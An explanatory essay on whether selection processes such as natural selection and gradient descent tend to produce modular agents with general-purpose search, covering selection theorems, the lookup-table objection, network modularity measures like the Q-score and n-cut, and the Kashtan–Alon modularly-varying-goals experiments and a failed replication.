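# Do selection pressures produce modular agents with general-purpose search?

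## What is a selection argument about an agent's internal structure?

A selection argument is an inference that systems probably share some property because a process kept the ones that performed well and dropped the rest. The familiar examples concern behaviour, such as animals avoiding poisonous food because the animals that ate it left fewer offspring. It is harder to infer a system's internal structure from its performance. The question here is whether doing well under selection makes a system likely to consist of modules, which are parts that interact with each other only through narrow interfaces, or to contain general-purpose search, a process that accepts many different goals and returns a plan for any one of them.

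A selection process is any process that keeps or adjusts systems according to their performance. In natural selection, organisms vary, some leave more offspring, and their heritable traits become more common. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, adjusts a single system. It calculates how a small change to each of the network's numerical parameters would affect the network's error on some examples, moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. Economic competition selects among traders, since those who keep losing money go bankrupt. *Understanding Selection Theorems*, an introductory essay from 2022, also includes AI researchers scrapping some designs and keeping others. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) applies an evolutionary model to the deployed copies of an AI model family. In the evolutionary model,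 selection favours whatever behaviour makes the population grow fastest in the long run.

In all these cases, selection is based on performance. Gradient descent changes a network's internals, but usually to reduce error in its output. Two networks that give the same outputs on every training example get the same score, however differently they work inside, unless training also penalizes something internal, such as the number of connections. Inferring an agent's structure from its performance therefore requires an argument.

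### A type for agents

In programming, a function's type signature is the kind of input it takes and the kind of output it returns. "Add 1" and "multiply by 2" are different functions with the same signature, number to number. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the foundations of agency, proposed a type signature for agents, *(A → B) → A*, in a short post of the same name.

Here A is the set of available actions and B is the set of outcomes. The inner part, A → B, is a function that assigns an outcome to every action, so it is a model of what the actions lead to. The whole expression describes a function that takes such a model and returns an action. Suppose someone leaving the house can take an umbrella or leave it, and will end up dry or wet. There are four possible models, because each of the two actions can lead to either of two outcomes. If the model says she stays dry only with the umbrella,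 she takes it. If it says she stays dry either way, she might as well leave it at home. An agent of Garrabrant's type is a rule that gives an action for each of the four models. This involves no loop in time, because the action depends on the model, which exists beforehand, and the outcome itself comes later.

With |A| actions and |B| outcomes, there are |B| to the power |A| possible models. If more than one outcome is possible, there are more models than actions, so at least two models must lead to the same action. A commenter on Garrabrant's post concluded that any agent of this type responds to certain features of its model and ignores the rest.

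Garrabrant's clearest example is argmax, which takes a function that scores each option and returns the option with the highest score. He also noted that gradient descent loosely resembles the type, because it converts information about how small parameter changes affect the result into a parameter change. But the type signature is easy to satisfy. A constant function also has it, a point raised in the discussion under the post. For example, someone who takes the umbrella regardless of the model fits the type without searching.

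The agent type is also ambiguous, as *riffing on the agent type* explains. On one reading, the agent holds a belief about how actions lead to outcomes and uses that belief to recommend an action. On the other, the world links actions to outcomes, and the agent tends to act differently when that link is different. A bacterium could fit the second reading without holding anything we'd want to call a belief, so evidence that an agent behaves this way is not by itself evidence that it uses such a belief to choose its actions.

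### Wentworth's programme

*Selection Theorems* (2021), by John Wentworth, proposes a research programme on such questions. Wentworth uses "selection theorem" to mean a result about which agent type signatures a process will select for in some broad class of environments. He uses "type signature" more broadly than programmers do, to cover what components an agent has and how to represent them, what passes between those components and the environment, and how this abstract description maps onto the low-level system that implements the agent. A selection theorem can be about optima and not mention selection, provided there is separate reason to think that a selection process moves toward those optima.

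The coherence theorems, which concern an agent that faces bets, are a worked example of a selection argument. A strategy is dominated if some other strategy does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. The theorems show that any strategy that is not dominated makes the same choices as an agent that assigns a probability to each state of the world and a utility (a number for how good it is) to each outcome, and always picks the bet with the highest expected utility. *Understanding Selection Theorems* gives the example of a floor-cleaning robot whose choices don't fit this pattern. The robot prefers polished floors until it has applied the polish, then prefers them bare, so it polishes and strips the same floor over and over, and anyone choosing among prototypes would discard it.

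These theorems show only that some set of probabilities and a utility function would match the agent's choices. They don't show that the agent contains a table of probabilities or a utility function. Even the behavioural result depends on the assumptions. When the agent has internal state, Wentworth's version of the argument yields several utilities, one for each "subagent", instead of one.

A few days later, in *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), Wentworth wrote that the problem he found most interesting was internal structure, specifically whether evolved agents have separate modules for their world model, goals and search process. Existing theorems barely address this question. An answer would help with what Wentworth considers a bottleneck in AI safety, which is that people looking for goal-directed processes inside trained systems don't know what kind of thing to look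 for. If the goal were a separate module, engineers might also be able to redirect the search by changing only that module.

His own answer is "yes", for large evolved agents in sufficiently complex environments. He presents this as a belief, with some reasons for it and some ideas for proofs. Brains, which are also products of natural selection, give some grounds for doubt. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes prediction as one of many faculties that brains use to regulate behaviour, and says that the parts that predict are not functionally separate from the parts that control muscles, store memories and process sensory feedback. This is evidence against a separate world-model module, at least in animals, but weaker evidence against other kinds of modularity. The paper also warns that much of the brain's organisation reflects contingent evolutionary constraints.

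### Broad and robust optima

Most existing selection theorems concern exact optimality, but Wentworth expects the important results to come from optima that are broad or robust. A broad optimum stays good under most small changes to its own parameters, as when most small mutations to a genome do the organism little harm. A robust optimum stays good under small changes to the environment, such as a slight but permanent shift in climate. An optimum can be broad without being robust, as with an organism that tolerates nearly every mutation but dies out when the winters get warmer.

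His reasons concern which designs selection can reach. Natural selection moves by small mutations, so if every near neighbour of a superb design has low fitness, there is no path to that design. Gradient descent also moves in small steps and has the same limitation. Robustness matters because a real process works with a finite number of winters, training examples or trading days, and a system that fits the accidents of one sample tends to do badly on the next. A theorem about the best possible design may therefore describe something that no real process produces.

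Exact optimality also provides no way to choose between two designs that behave identically, even if one sits on a much broader peak than the other. Breadth depends on how a system's parameters produce its behaviour, so an argument about structure can use it to distinguish between such designs.

### Behaviour, architecture and the lookup table

Garrabrant asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Later writers call this the agent structure problem, and *Agent structure problem* states it as a "pre-formal conjecture" that a system with agent-like behaviour probably has agent-like structure. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, which grew out of a 2024 AI Safety Camp project, defines agent-like behaviour as steering the world towards a specific target that it would not otherwise have hit. Its working hypothesis is that agent-like structure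 includes a world model that updates on observations, a planning module that proposes actions and uses the model to predict their results, and a representation of values used to choose among those results.

The standard obstacle to selection arguments is the lookup table. For any finite record of an agent's behaviour, a table can list the action that followed each sequence of observations. A machine that only looks up the right row will act exactly as the agent did. It gets the same score without a planning module, so performance alone, however good, is not enough to establish that an agent has one.

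Nobody expects selection to produce such a table for a hard task, because the table would be too large. Alex's Notes, a set of reading notes on Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, give the number of rows as |P| + |P|² + … + |P|ᵀ, where |P| is the number of possible percepts and T is the agent's lifetime. For chess the table would need 10¹⁵⁰ entries, and the known universe has fewer than 10⁸⁰ atoms. Filling the table with good chess moves would also seem to require something that can already play chess. Garrabrant's longer version of the conjecture allows for this by accepting agent-like architecture in either the program or its causal history.

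A short rule is a more realistic alternative to search than a lookup table. In an example from the AI Safety Camp write-up, the environments are mazes without loops, so an agent that follows the rule "stay against the left wall" always reaches the end without a map or a plan. Ruling out lookup tables therefore doesn't leave search as the only candidate.

An argument from performance to structure has to add a premise, and the available ones concern size, cost, novelty or the path that selection takes. Alfred Harwood works out a version of the size premise in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025). Suppose a table has N entries, counting inputs and outputs separately, and that the distinct entry i appears fᵢ times. The most economical code gives common entries short codewords, of log₂(N/fᵢ) bits each, so the table takes up at least

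L = Σ fᵢ log₂(N/fᵢ) bits.

A lookup table with N entries, all different, takes N log₂ N bits, counting each input and each output as an entry. The table grows with every test, while a program that computes the function stays the same length. Suppose a black box runs a 10,000-bit program and answers 502 questions correctly, with all 1,004 inputs and outputs distinct. A table of these questions and answers would need about 10,011 bits, so the box does not contain one.

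Harwood rightly calls this a "very weak" selection theorem. The program might compute some other function that agrees on those 502 inputs, or it might be a hybrid that, for instance, calculates a number's last digit and then looks up the square of that digit. The permitted length also can't be too small, or no program will perform well, agents included, so the AI Safety Camp write-up never sets the bound below the length of an actual agent.

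Novel situations can rule out lookup tables even when there is no limit on table length. A finite table has no row for a situation outside it, so it will fail in a large enough class of environments, whereas a system that models its surroundings may still work. A premise about resource use applies when selection penalizes the use of something internal, such as energy, computing time or wiring. A premise about the path concerns which designs a process can reach by the steps available to it, and arguments about broad optima are of this kind.

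### What a selection argument can conclude

Selection *permits* a property if systems that have it can do as well as any others. It *favours* the property if having it makes a system more likely to survive, and *forces* it if no system without it performs well enough to survive. People often confuse these claims. Classical control theory shows that an agent can act optimally by keeping a belief state, a running set of probabilities about the situation it is in. Nayebi (2026) points out in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that this result proves belief states are sufficient but not that they are necessary. He sets out to prove that they are necessary too.

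Selection arguments also differ in whether their conclusions are about behaviour, stored information or architecture. Coherence theorems and *Alignment by Socialization* draw conclusions about behaviour. Other arguments are about stored information. If two histories call for different actions, the agent's memory must differ between them, or it will treat them alike. Nayebi proves that an agent with low average regret (a small shortfall from the best possible score) on suitable prediction tasks must keep the distinctions that the tasks test. He adds that no theorem can show that an agent must keep distinctions that the goals never test.

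An agent's architecture is how it holds and uses that information. The same distinctions could sit in one compact module or be spread across a whole network, and a lookup table can preserve them without any planning. Nayebi's theorems concern the information that selection "forces" an agent to hold, while the agent structure conjecture is that the agent "probably" has a certain architecture. Neither supports the claim that selection forces a particular architecture.

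Knowing an agent's internal structure helps to predict its behaviour on inputs nobody has tested. In the discussion under his post, Harwood imagines two AI systems that perform equally well in training, one by computing the optimal strategy and the other by looking it up in a table. They can behave differently on an input that isn't in the table.

### How such arguments fail

For almost any task, some ad hoc design will do well without the structure in question, and selection may find it. A theorem about architecture should therefore be probabilistic. The wall-follower refutes the claim that selection forces search in loop-free mazes, but a single example is much weaker evidence against a claim about what selection favours. A critic of that second claim has to show that the process easily finds many unstructured designs, or that structured designs are not the majority of those it keeps.

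A defender of a selection argument can claim either that most good designs are structured or that the selection process reaches structured designs more easily. Even if most well-performing networks drawn at random are modular, it doesn't follow that gradient descent would pick modular ones, because gradient descent doesn't draw at random.

It also matters whether the argument relies on a mechanism, like natural selection, or only a criterion, like never accepting a set of bets that is certain to lose money. With only a criterion, a theorist still has to explain what enforces it, and can easily build the desired conclusion into the definition of success.

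The remaining weak point is the assumption about the environment. A proof has to assume a class of environments varied enough to penalise every design that lacks the property. Loop-free mazes are not varied enough, because they never penalise the wall-follower. But the more variety a proof assumes, the more varied a real selection process must be for the theorem to apply. Coherence theorems, for example, rely on bets that would punish each inconsistency in an agent's choices, and an animal looking for food probably meets very few of them.

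## What counts as a module, and how is modularity measured?

Testing whether selection favours modules requires some way to tell how modular a system is, and researchers use the word "module" in at least three senses. A module can be a part whose elements connect densely with each other and sparsely with the rest of the system. It can be a part that specialises in a job of its own. Or it can be a part with a narrow interface, meaning that little information passes between it and everything else. (The mental modules of the philosopher Jerry Fodor and of evolutionary psychology have to meet further conditions.)

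A system can be modular in structure without being modular in function. Suppose a network calculates shopping bills, including tax, by averaging the totals from two identical circuits. Each circuit is densely connected internally and has no connections to the other, but neither has a separate function, because both do the whole task.

Now suppose one part adds up the prices and the other works out the tax, so each part has its own job. With a single tax rate, the tax part needs only the subtotal, so the interface is narrow and carries one number. If different goods have different rates, the tax part needs every price separately, so the interface is wide even though the division of labour is the same.

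A part can also specialise without dense connections inside it. In many neural networks, neurons sit in layers and connect only to the layers before and after, so a group of neurons in one layer that all respond to car wheels has no internal connections.

### The Q-score

To measure how densely parts are connected, researchers draw the system as a graph, with a node for each element and an edge for each connection, and divide the nodes into groups. An obvious score is the share of edges that stay inside a group. But this share reaches its maximum of 1 when a single group contains every node, which is no division at all. Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, therefore subtract the share that chance would produce. Their measure, the Q-score, is

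Q = Σᵢ (eᵢᵢ − aᵢ²),

where eᵢᵢ is the share of all edges that have both ends in group i, and aᵢ is the share of all edge ends that belong to nodes in group i. If edges connected nodes without regard to the groups, a share aᵢ² of them would have both ends in group i, and Q would be 0.

Two triangles joined by one edge form a graph with 6 nodes and 7 edges. Each triangle contains 3 of the 7 edges and half of the 14 edge ends. With each triangle as a group, Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), or about 0.36. Putting all six nodes in one group gives Q = 1 − 1 = 0. Moving one end of the bridge into the other triangle's group gives about 0.12.

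In *Modularity and community structure in networks*, Newman works with pairs of nodes instead. In that form, the score is

Q = (1/2m) Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m) δᵢⱼ,

where m is the number of edges, Aᵢⱼ is the number of edges between nodes i and j, and kᵢ is the number of edges at node i. The last factor, δᵢⱼ, is 1 if the two nodes are in the same group and 0 otherwise. The term kᵢkⱼ/2m is the number of edges that random wiring would put between i and j on average. Newman's point is that a good division has fewer edges between groups than we'd expect, which is a stronger condition than having few. Random wiring would put 3.5 edges between the two triangles on average, and the actual graph has 1.

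Newman and Girvan found that networks with strong community structure typically score between about 0.3 and 0.7, and *Finding community structure in very large networks* treats a score above about 0.3 as a good sign of such structure. But scores are hard to compare between networks. With g equal groups, Q can't exceed 1 − 1/g, so the two triangles can't score above 0.5. Researchers also usually don't know the groups in advance, so they use an algorithm to search for the division with the highest Q. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* explains that this search can find a high score even in a random network, especially a sparse one.

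Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007), in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, correct for this with a normalised score:

Qₘ = (Q_real − Q_rand) / (Q_max − Q_rand).

Here Q_rand is the average Q of a hundred random networks whose nodes have the same numbers of edges as the real network's, and Q_max is 1 − 1/M for a network with M modules. A network that is no more modular than its random counterparts scores 0. For the two triangles, we can go through all the random counterparts by hand. There are 54 graphs, including the original, in which the same two nodes have three edges each and the other four have two. Their best Q-scores average 0.185, so Qₘ = (0.357 − 0.185)/(0.5 − 0.185), or about 0.55.

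Even a normalised modularity score doesn't measure function, so Parter and colleagues separately checked whether the chemicals in each structural module shared a metabolic role, such as making amino acids. Most modules in *E. coli* had one such role, but those in *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside aphids, more often contained chemicals with different roles.

### Turning a neural network into a graph

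Q fits neural networks poorly because a graph doesn't capture everything in them. Their connections have positive or negative weights, and a neuron's response also depends on its bias, a constant it adds to its weighted inputs. Computing a graph score requires choosing how to turn the weights and biases into edges.

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper et al., 2021) uses the absolute value of each weight as the strength of each edge and leaves out the biases. In image-recognition networks, where a connection between two channels is a small grid of weights, it adds up the absolute values in the grid. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan et al., 2021) also tries a graph based on activity, in which the strength of an edge is the squared rank correlation between two neurons, so neurons can share a strong edge without being connected in the network.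 It's hard to see a principled reason to prefer any of these methods.

The strength of a connection can also be a bad guide to its influence. Suppose two neurons always have the same activity, and both connect to a third, one with a weight of 5 and the other with a weight of −5. The graph has two strong edges, but the signals cancel and the third neuron gets no net input from them. Or a neuron's bias may be so negative that it never activates, in which case its connections have no effect.

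Two networks can even behave identically but have different graphs. Many networks use neurons that output zero when their total input is negative and otherwise output the total unchanged. Multiplying such a neuron's bias and incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten doesn't change the function the network computes. But it changes the graph's edge weights, so the Q-score will generally change too.

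Filan and colleagues measure modularity with the normalised cut, or n-cut, instead of Q. For each group of neurons Xᵢ, they take W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ), the total weight of the edges that lead out of the group. They divide this by vol(Xᵢ), which is the sum, over the neurons in the group, of the weights of all their edges. Then they add up the results:

n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) / vol(Xᵢ).

A low n-cut means a modular network. The two triangles have an n-cut of 1/7 + 1/7 = 2/7. If we pick a group at random, then pick one of its edge ends with probability proportional to edge weight, the chance that the edge leads out of the group is the n-cut divided by the number of groups. For the triangles, this is 1/7. The simplest networks that Filan and colleagues used had 12 groups and n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4 before training, so on average about 86% of the weight at a group's edge ends belonged to edges that left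 the group.

If all k groups have the same volume, then Q = 1 − 1/k − (n-cut)/k. The two measures therefore rank such divisions in the same order, and switching between them does not address cancelling connections or missing biases. The n-cut also has a weakness when the groups are very unequal. Filan and colleagues occasionally got scores near zero because a few neurons had become almost disconnected from the rest, and they retrained those networks. They also shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and compared the trained network with the shuffled ones, because a few large weights among many small ones can lower the n-cut by themselves.

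### Removing and isolating parts

Hod and colleagues look for specialisation more directly. After an algorithm groups the neurons, they switch off one group within a layer, measure how much performance drops, and compare this with the drop for 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. They call a group important if removing it hurts performance, and coherent if its neurons tend to respond to the same features of the input. The tests are based on an idealised modular network, in which every subtask is necessary, only one group performs it, and that group performs nothing else.

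Real networks can fail these tests for other reasons. In the network with two copies of the billing circuit, leaving one copy out of the average does no harm, so neither copy counts as important. A group can also be important without being specialised, because it does a little of everything and the rest of the network can't work without it. The coherence test helps catch such cases, but neurons that respond to the same feature don't necessarily work together.

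Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, investigated how much structural modularity it takes to produce specialisation. They built a network out of two densely connected sub-networks of 100 neurons and gave each one a picture of a different handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if not. Each sub-network could specialise in recognising its own digit, because it only needed one bit from the other, namely whether the other digit was odd or even. Béna and Goodman varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the sub-networks that were present, from a single connection in each direction up to all 10,000. For this design,

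Q = ½ × (1 − p)/(1 + p).

They measured specialisation in three ways:

- They retrained a sub-network's output connections and compared how well it could name its own digit and the other one. To make this informative, they had to squeeze its output through five neurons. Without the bottleneck, even a sub-network with random, untrained connections could name the digits very well after its output connections were retrained.
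- They searched for the 5% of the network's weights that were best at recognising one digit, and counted how many were in that digit's own sub-network.
- They measured how similar a sub-network's activity stayed when one digit was the same and the other could change.

On all three measures, the sub-networks became more specialised as the connections between them became sparser, but they became highly specialised only when those connections were extremely sparse. On the retraining and activity measures, specialisation didn't start to rise until Q passed 0.49, out of a maximum of 0.5. At Q = 0.35, there was little or no specialisation on any measure.

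A Q of 0.35 almost matches the score of the two triangles and passes the usual threshold for community structure. In this network it corresponds to p ≈ 0.18, or nearly 1,800 connections in each direction, which is far more than necessary for a task that needs one bit. The sub-networks hardly divided the work. This is a single hand-built task, and the experimenters imposed the sparsity, so the result doesn't show how often structural and functional modularity differ in systems shaped by selection. But it does show that a moderately high Q doesn't guarantee specialisation. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) makes a similar point, that separating modules in an architecture doesn't guarantee that they acquire meaningful roles.

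### Measuring what passes between parts

If a module is a part with a narrow interface, it seems natural to measure the interface in bits. Counting connections is inadequate because connections can carry very different amounts of information. A neuron that responds only to whether a signal is positive gets at most one bit from it, and about 0.47 bits if the signal is positive nine times out of ten.

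The standard measure of shared information is mutual information, which is how much knowing the state of one part, B, reduces uncertainty about the state of another part, C:

I(B;C) = Σ P(b,c) log₂ [P(b,c) / (P(b)P(c))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of states b and c. The trouble is that two parts that never communicate can share a lot of information because both see the same input. Suppose one part of a network counts the people in a photograph and another counts the chairs. Photographs with more people tend to have more chairs, so each count helps to predict the other even if no signal ever passes between the two parts. If both parts simply record the same coin toss, they share a full bit.

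Subtracting the information that the input accounts for doesn't solve this. In a network with no randomness, the input determines the state of every part, so B and C share no further information once the input is known, even though C may depend heavily on B. For example, suppose B tests whether a large number is prime and passes the answer to C. The number already determines the answer, but without B, C would have to do the test itself.

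A team at the 2022 AI Safety Camp proposed to measure what happens when an experimenter intervenes on B. The experimenter first runs the network on its training data and records how often B takes each state. In a second run, she forces B into states drawn from that record, whatever the input happens to be, and observes how C responds. The proposed measure is

Σ P(b) P(c|do(b)) log₂ [P(c|do(b)) / P(c)],

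where P(c|do(b)) is the probability that C is in state c when the experimenter has set B to b. With the shared coin toss, forcing B to "heads" makes no difference to C, and the measure is 0. If C copies B, it is one bit.

This is closer to the idea of an interface than any measure based on weights. But the team had no proof that the formula was right, and had tried it only on a coin-toss thought experiment. Forcing B into states that don't match the input may also put the network in conditions that never occur in normal use. Trying every division to find the one with the least exchange is infeasible for a real network, since even 40 neurons can be split into two groups in more than 500 billion ways.

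Using neurons as the basic elements is also a problem, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A module might therefore be a set of activity patterns spread over many neurons, and the same neurons might take part in several modules. Sorting neurons into separate groups would not find such modules, whether the score is Q, the n-cut or bits exchanged.

### Modular change in the environment

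In some explanations of modularity, modular systems come from modular changes in the environment, so these explanations also need a definition of modular change. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) describes modularly varying goals as goals that change over time while keeping the same set of sub-problems. A change in the tax rate is an example for the billing network, because the network still has to add up prices and work out tax. This description assumes that someone can identify the sub-problems.

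*Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* defines a modular goal as one that a modular structure can satisfy. In the paper's models, structures and goals are both matrices, and a structure is modular if its non-zero entries form separate blocks along the diagonal.

The 2022 AI Safety Camp team applied the same idea to neural networks whose training goal changes. Suppose training switches between two goals, L₁ and L₂. The team calls this variation modular if some network N₁ does well on L₁, some network N₂ does well on L₂, and the two differ only in the parameters of a single submodule. The definition doesn't require anyone to recognise the sub-problems. For simplicity, the team took "does well" to mean reaching the lowest possible error, and considered only networks with many more parameters than necessary.

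Those spare parameters make the definition too easy to satisfy. If a network can solve either task with 10% of its parameters, N₁ and N₂ can hold their whole solutions to L₁ and L₂ in the same 10%. The other 90% can be identical in the two networks because they do nothing in either. By this definition, switching from adding up bills to recognising faces would be a modular change. A reader raised this point, and the team conceded it.

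One possible repair is to require that removing the shared parameters would damage both networks. That would rule out the idle 90%, but it would also bring back the difficulties of testing what a part does. Even the repaired definition would guarantee only that a modular pair of solutions exists. Some non-modular networks may need even smaller changes to get from one goal to the other, and nothing in the definition implies that selection would favor the modular pair over them.

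## Does a changing environment select for modules?

The usual explanation of how a changing environment could select for modules is that its goals vary modularly, meaning that they change but keep the same subproblems. In the Weizmann Institute's *Switching Goals*, the biologist Nadav Kashtan gives eating, escaping predators and reproducing as examples, since an organism must do all three in any environment, though in different combinations. A modular design can adapt by changing only the part that combines the results. In a tangled design, where most parts affect most others, the same change may require adjustments throughout. The modular design should therefore recover faster after each change of goal, and if the goal changes often enough, its descendants should come to outnumber the rest.

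The 2022 AI Safety Camp team attributed the advantage to a smaller search. If the part that has to change contains a tenth of a network's parameters, selection has a tenth as many dimensions to search. The team guessed that, for gradient descent near an optimum, search time grows somewhere between the square root of the number of parameters and the number itself. A tenfold reduction in parameters would make adaptation about three to ten times faster. The speedup could be larger where the search also has to escape poor solutions.

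Kashtan and colleagues point out that non-modular solutions are far more numerous than modular ones and usually perform better at any single goal. Modular designs therefore have to make up for this disadvantage by adapting faster when the goal changes. Suppose a non-modular design, once adapted, leaves 2% more offspring per generation than a modular one. After each change of goal it takes 12 generations to adapt, during which it leaves 20% fewer, while the modular design adapts at once. If the goal changes every 20 generations, the modular design easily outcompetes the non-modular one. If it changes less often than about every 147 generations, the non-modular design does better. So for selection to favor modularity, the changes have to be frequent as well as modular.

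### Circuits and retinas

Kashtan and Uri Alon tested the idea in 2005 with genetic algorithms, which keep a population of candidate designs, copy the better ones with random mutations, and repeat. In one experiment, the designs were logic circuits made of NAND gates, whose output is off only when both inputs are on. The goals were

G₁ = (x XOR y) AND (w XOR z)

G₂ = (x XOR y) OR (w XOR z),

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. When the goal was always G₁, evolution typically produced compact circuits with no clear division into parts. Kashtan and colleagues show one with 10 gates. When the goal switched between G₁ and G₂ every 20 generations, the typical circuit was less compact and modular. Their example has 11 gates in three modules: one for each XOR, and one that computes AND or OR and changes its wiring at each switch.

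The other experiment used small neural networks that took input from a "retina" four pixels wide and two pixels high. Certain patterns on the left half counted as L, and certain patterns on the right half as R. Networks that evolved when the goal was always to recognise "L and R" were not modular. When the goal alternated between "L and R" and "L or R", Kashtan and Alon reported networks with one module for each side and a small final part that combined their outputs.

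Their controls help identify the cause. *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (Lorenz, Jeng and Deem, 2012) recounts that randomly varying goals did not produce modules in these simulations, so change alone was not enough. When the systems started out modular but had a fixed goal, their modularity quickly declined.

Changing goals also affected how fast evolution found a solution. In *Varying environments can speed up evolution*, Kashtan, Noor and Alon (2007) counted the generations that a random starting population needed to reach a given goal, and found the greatest speedup under modularly varying goals. For logic circuits, the speedup grew roughly as the 0.7th power of the time needed under a fixed goal. So a goal that takes ten times as long as another under fixed conditions would take only about twice as long under varying ones. The paper attributes the speedup to changes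 of goal pushing the population away from local maxima, designs that every small change makes worse.

This effect isn't universal. Goals that varied at random sped up evolution only some of the time. *The variability of evolvability*, which compares variable and static environments in 105 experimental set-ups, also reports that the effect of variability on the highest fitness reached differed between set-ups. Even faster evolution isn't evidence of modules, because a change of goal could move a population away from a poor solution without making the next one modular.

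In a later variant, the goals differed between places instead of over time. Lorenz and colleagues report that without extinctions, the networks evolved to be highly optimal but not modular. Modules appeared when some populations went extinct, apparently because modular networks could adapt quickly to the empty niches. This fits the argument, because each extinction creates another situation that favors fast adaptation.

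### A model with an exact solution

Simulations show that modules appeared, but it can be hard to tell why. In 2009, Kashtan and colleagues therefore built a model simple enough to solve with algebra. The evolving structure is an N × N matrix A, which turns a list of N input numbers, v, into a list of N outputs, Av. A goal consists of k inputs and the correct output for each. With the inputs as the columns of a matrix V and the correct outputs as the columns of U, the fitness is

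F(A) = F₀ − ε‖A‖² − ‖AV − U‖².

Here ‖A‖² is the sum of the squares of A's entries, F₀ is the greatest possible benefit, and ε is a small number. The term with ε penalizes building and maintaining the structure, and the last term penalizes wrong outputs.

The smallest case has two inputs and two outputs. Goal 1 is to turn (1, 1) into (1, 1), and goal 2 is to turn (1, −1) into (1, −1). The identity matrix, which passes each input straight to its own output, is modular and solves both. But a different matrix is fitter under goal 1 alone. Goal 1 only requires the first row of A to satisfy a₁₁ + a₁₂ = 1. The row (½, ½) does this, and its squares sum to ½, whereas those of (1, 0) sum to 1. The second row works the same way, so the fittest matrix mixes both inputs into both outputs, with a penalty of ε instead of the identity matrix's 2ε.

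Goal 2 requires a₁₁ − a₁₂ = 1. The only row that satisfies both equations is (1, 0), the modular one. In the model, each entry of A changes at a rate proportional to the slope of the fitness function. If the goals alternate quickly and get equal time, A in effect climbs the average of the two fitness functions. For these two goals the average works out as

F₀ − ε‖A‖² − ‖A − I‖²,

where I is the identity matrix. The maximum is at A = I/(1 + ε), whose entries off the diagonal are exactly zero. Unequal shares of time lead to nearly the same result, unless one goal takes up almost all of it.

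In the model, switching quickly between goals also speeds up convergence. Under goal 1 alone, the distance from A to the nearest solution shrinks as e^(−2(2+ε)t), but the remaining distance to the optimal solution shrinks only as e^(−2εt). If ε is 0.01, the first distance halves in about 0.17 units of time and the second in about 35. Under fast switching there is no slow direction, and every entry converges as e^(−2(1+ε)t). The speedup is therefore proportional to 1/ε. If the goals stop varying, a modular matrix drifts towards the optimal, mixed one over a time of about 1/ε.

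This speedup differs somewhat from the one in the circuit simulations, which was in how long a population took to solve the goal at all. In the linear model, evolution solves a fixed goal quickly but takes a long time to reduce the cost of the solution. Kashtan and colleagues acknowledge that the model has no local maxima, which are a large part of the difficulty in evolving circuits.

For larger matrices, the modular result depends on several conditions:

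- Each goal must have many solutions, which is why k is less than N. In one example with N = 3, the cheapest solution to a single goal costs 3.7ε and the modular solution costs 5ε.
- The goals together must contain N linearly independent inputs, so that only one matrix can solve them all.
- That matrix must be block-diagonal, and so modular.
- The goals must switch before A has time to drift to the cheapest solution for the current one.

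If the goals share no solution, which is usual for random goals when N is greater than 2, A settles on a value that does badly on all of them. If they share a non-modular solution, switching between the goals leads quickly to that solution. In this model, modules appear because the experimenters chose goals whose only common solution is modular.

The example with two inputs doesn't illustrate faster adaptation either. Once A is close to the identity matrix, it hardly has to change when the goal switches, because the same matrix solves both goals. A logic circuit whose goal switches between AND and OR does have to change every time, because the same output can't compute both.

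Kashtan and colleagues make their model more like the circuits by using two goals whose modular solutions differ by a small amount, η. Evolution first makes A modular, then moves it back and forth between the two solutions. Each goal has to last long enough for A to make this small adjustment, but not so long that A drifts away from modularity.

Simulations of this kind can also produce modules without changing goals. In *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, Friedlander and colleagues varied how mutations work. Modular goals led to modular structures when a mutation multiplied a connection's strength by a random number, but not when it added a random number. Multiplication leaves a connection near zero once it gets there, whereas addition keeps moving it away. Finding modules in a system is therefore weak evidence that its goals varied.

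### A replication that found no modules

The AI Safety Camp team tried to replicate the retina experiment in 2022. Their networks were not modular under either the fixed goal or alternating goals, and changing the mutation rate, the population size and the method of selection made no difference. The team didn't attempt the circuit experiment, and their rules for choosing parents were simpler than Kashtan and Alon's. The team argued that such details shouldn't matter if the effect is as general as it is supposed to be.

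Other simulations show that such details can matter. In *Why Don't the Modules Dominate?*, Qin, Gedeon and McKay (2018) evolved networks of genes and then added a second target. Modularity fell when they chose parents in small tournaments and always kept the ten best networks, but rose when they chose parents in proportion to fitness and did not automatically keep the best networks. The failed replication is therefore good evidence that the retina result is fragile, but not that Kashtan and Alon's report was wrong.

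The team's explanation was that the experiment repeats the same two goals too often. If the goal switched from "L and R" to "L or R" only once, selection would not already have favored the non-modular networks that happen to need the smallest change. Repeating the switch hundreds of times selects for the networks that handle it best.

For example, a network could count how many sides of the retina contain a pattern and fire its output neuron when the count reaches two. To switch from "L and R" to "L or R", it would only have to lower the threshold to one. Neither goal depends on which side a pattern is on, so the network doesn't have to keep the sides separate. This shortcut would fail on a new goal such as "L but not R".

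The proposed remedy was to draw each goal at random from a large set with the same subproblems and never use one twice, so that no network could become tuned to a particular switch. The retina task is too small for this, because there are only ten ways to combine two yes-or-no answers so that both matter. At one switch every 20 generations, new goals would run out after 200 generations. Four subproblems can be combined in 64,594 ways, which would be enough, but the team worried that evolution might not find a good solution if the goal changed so unpredictably.

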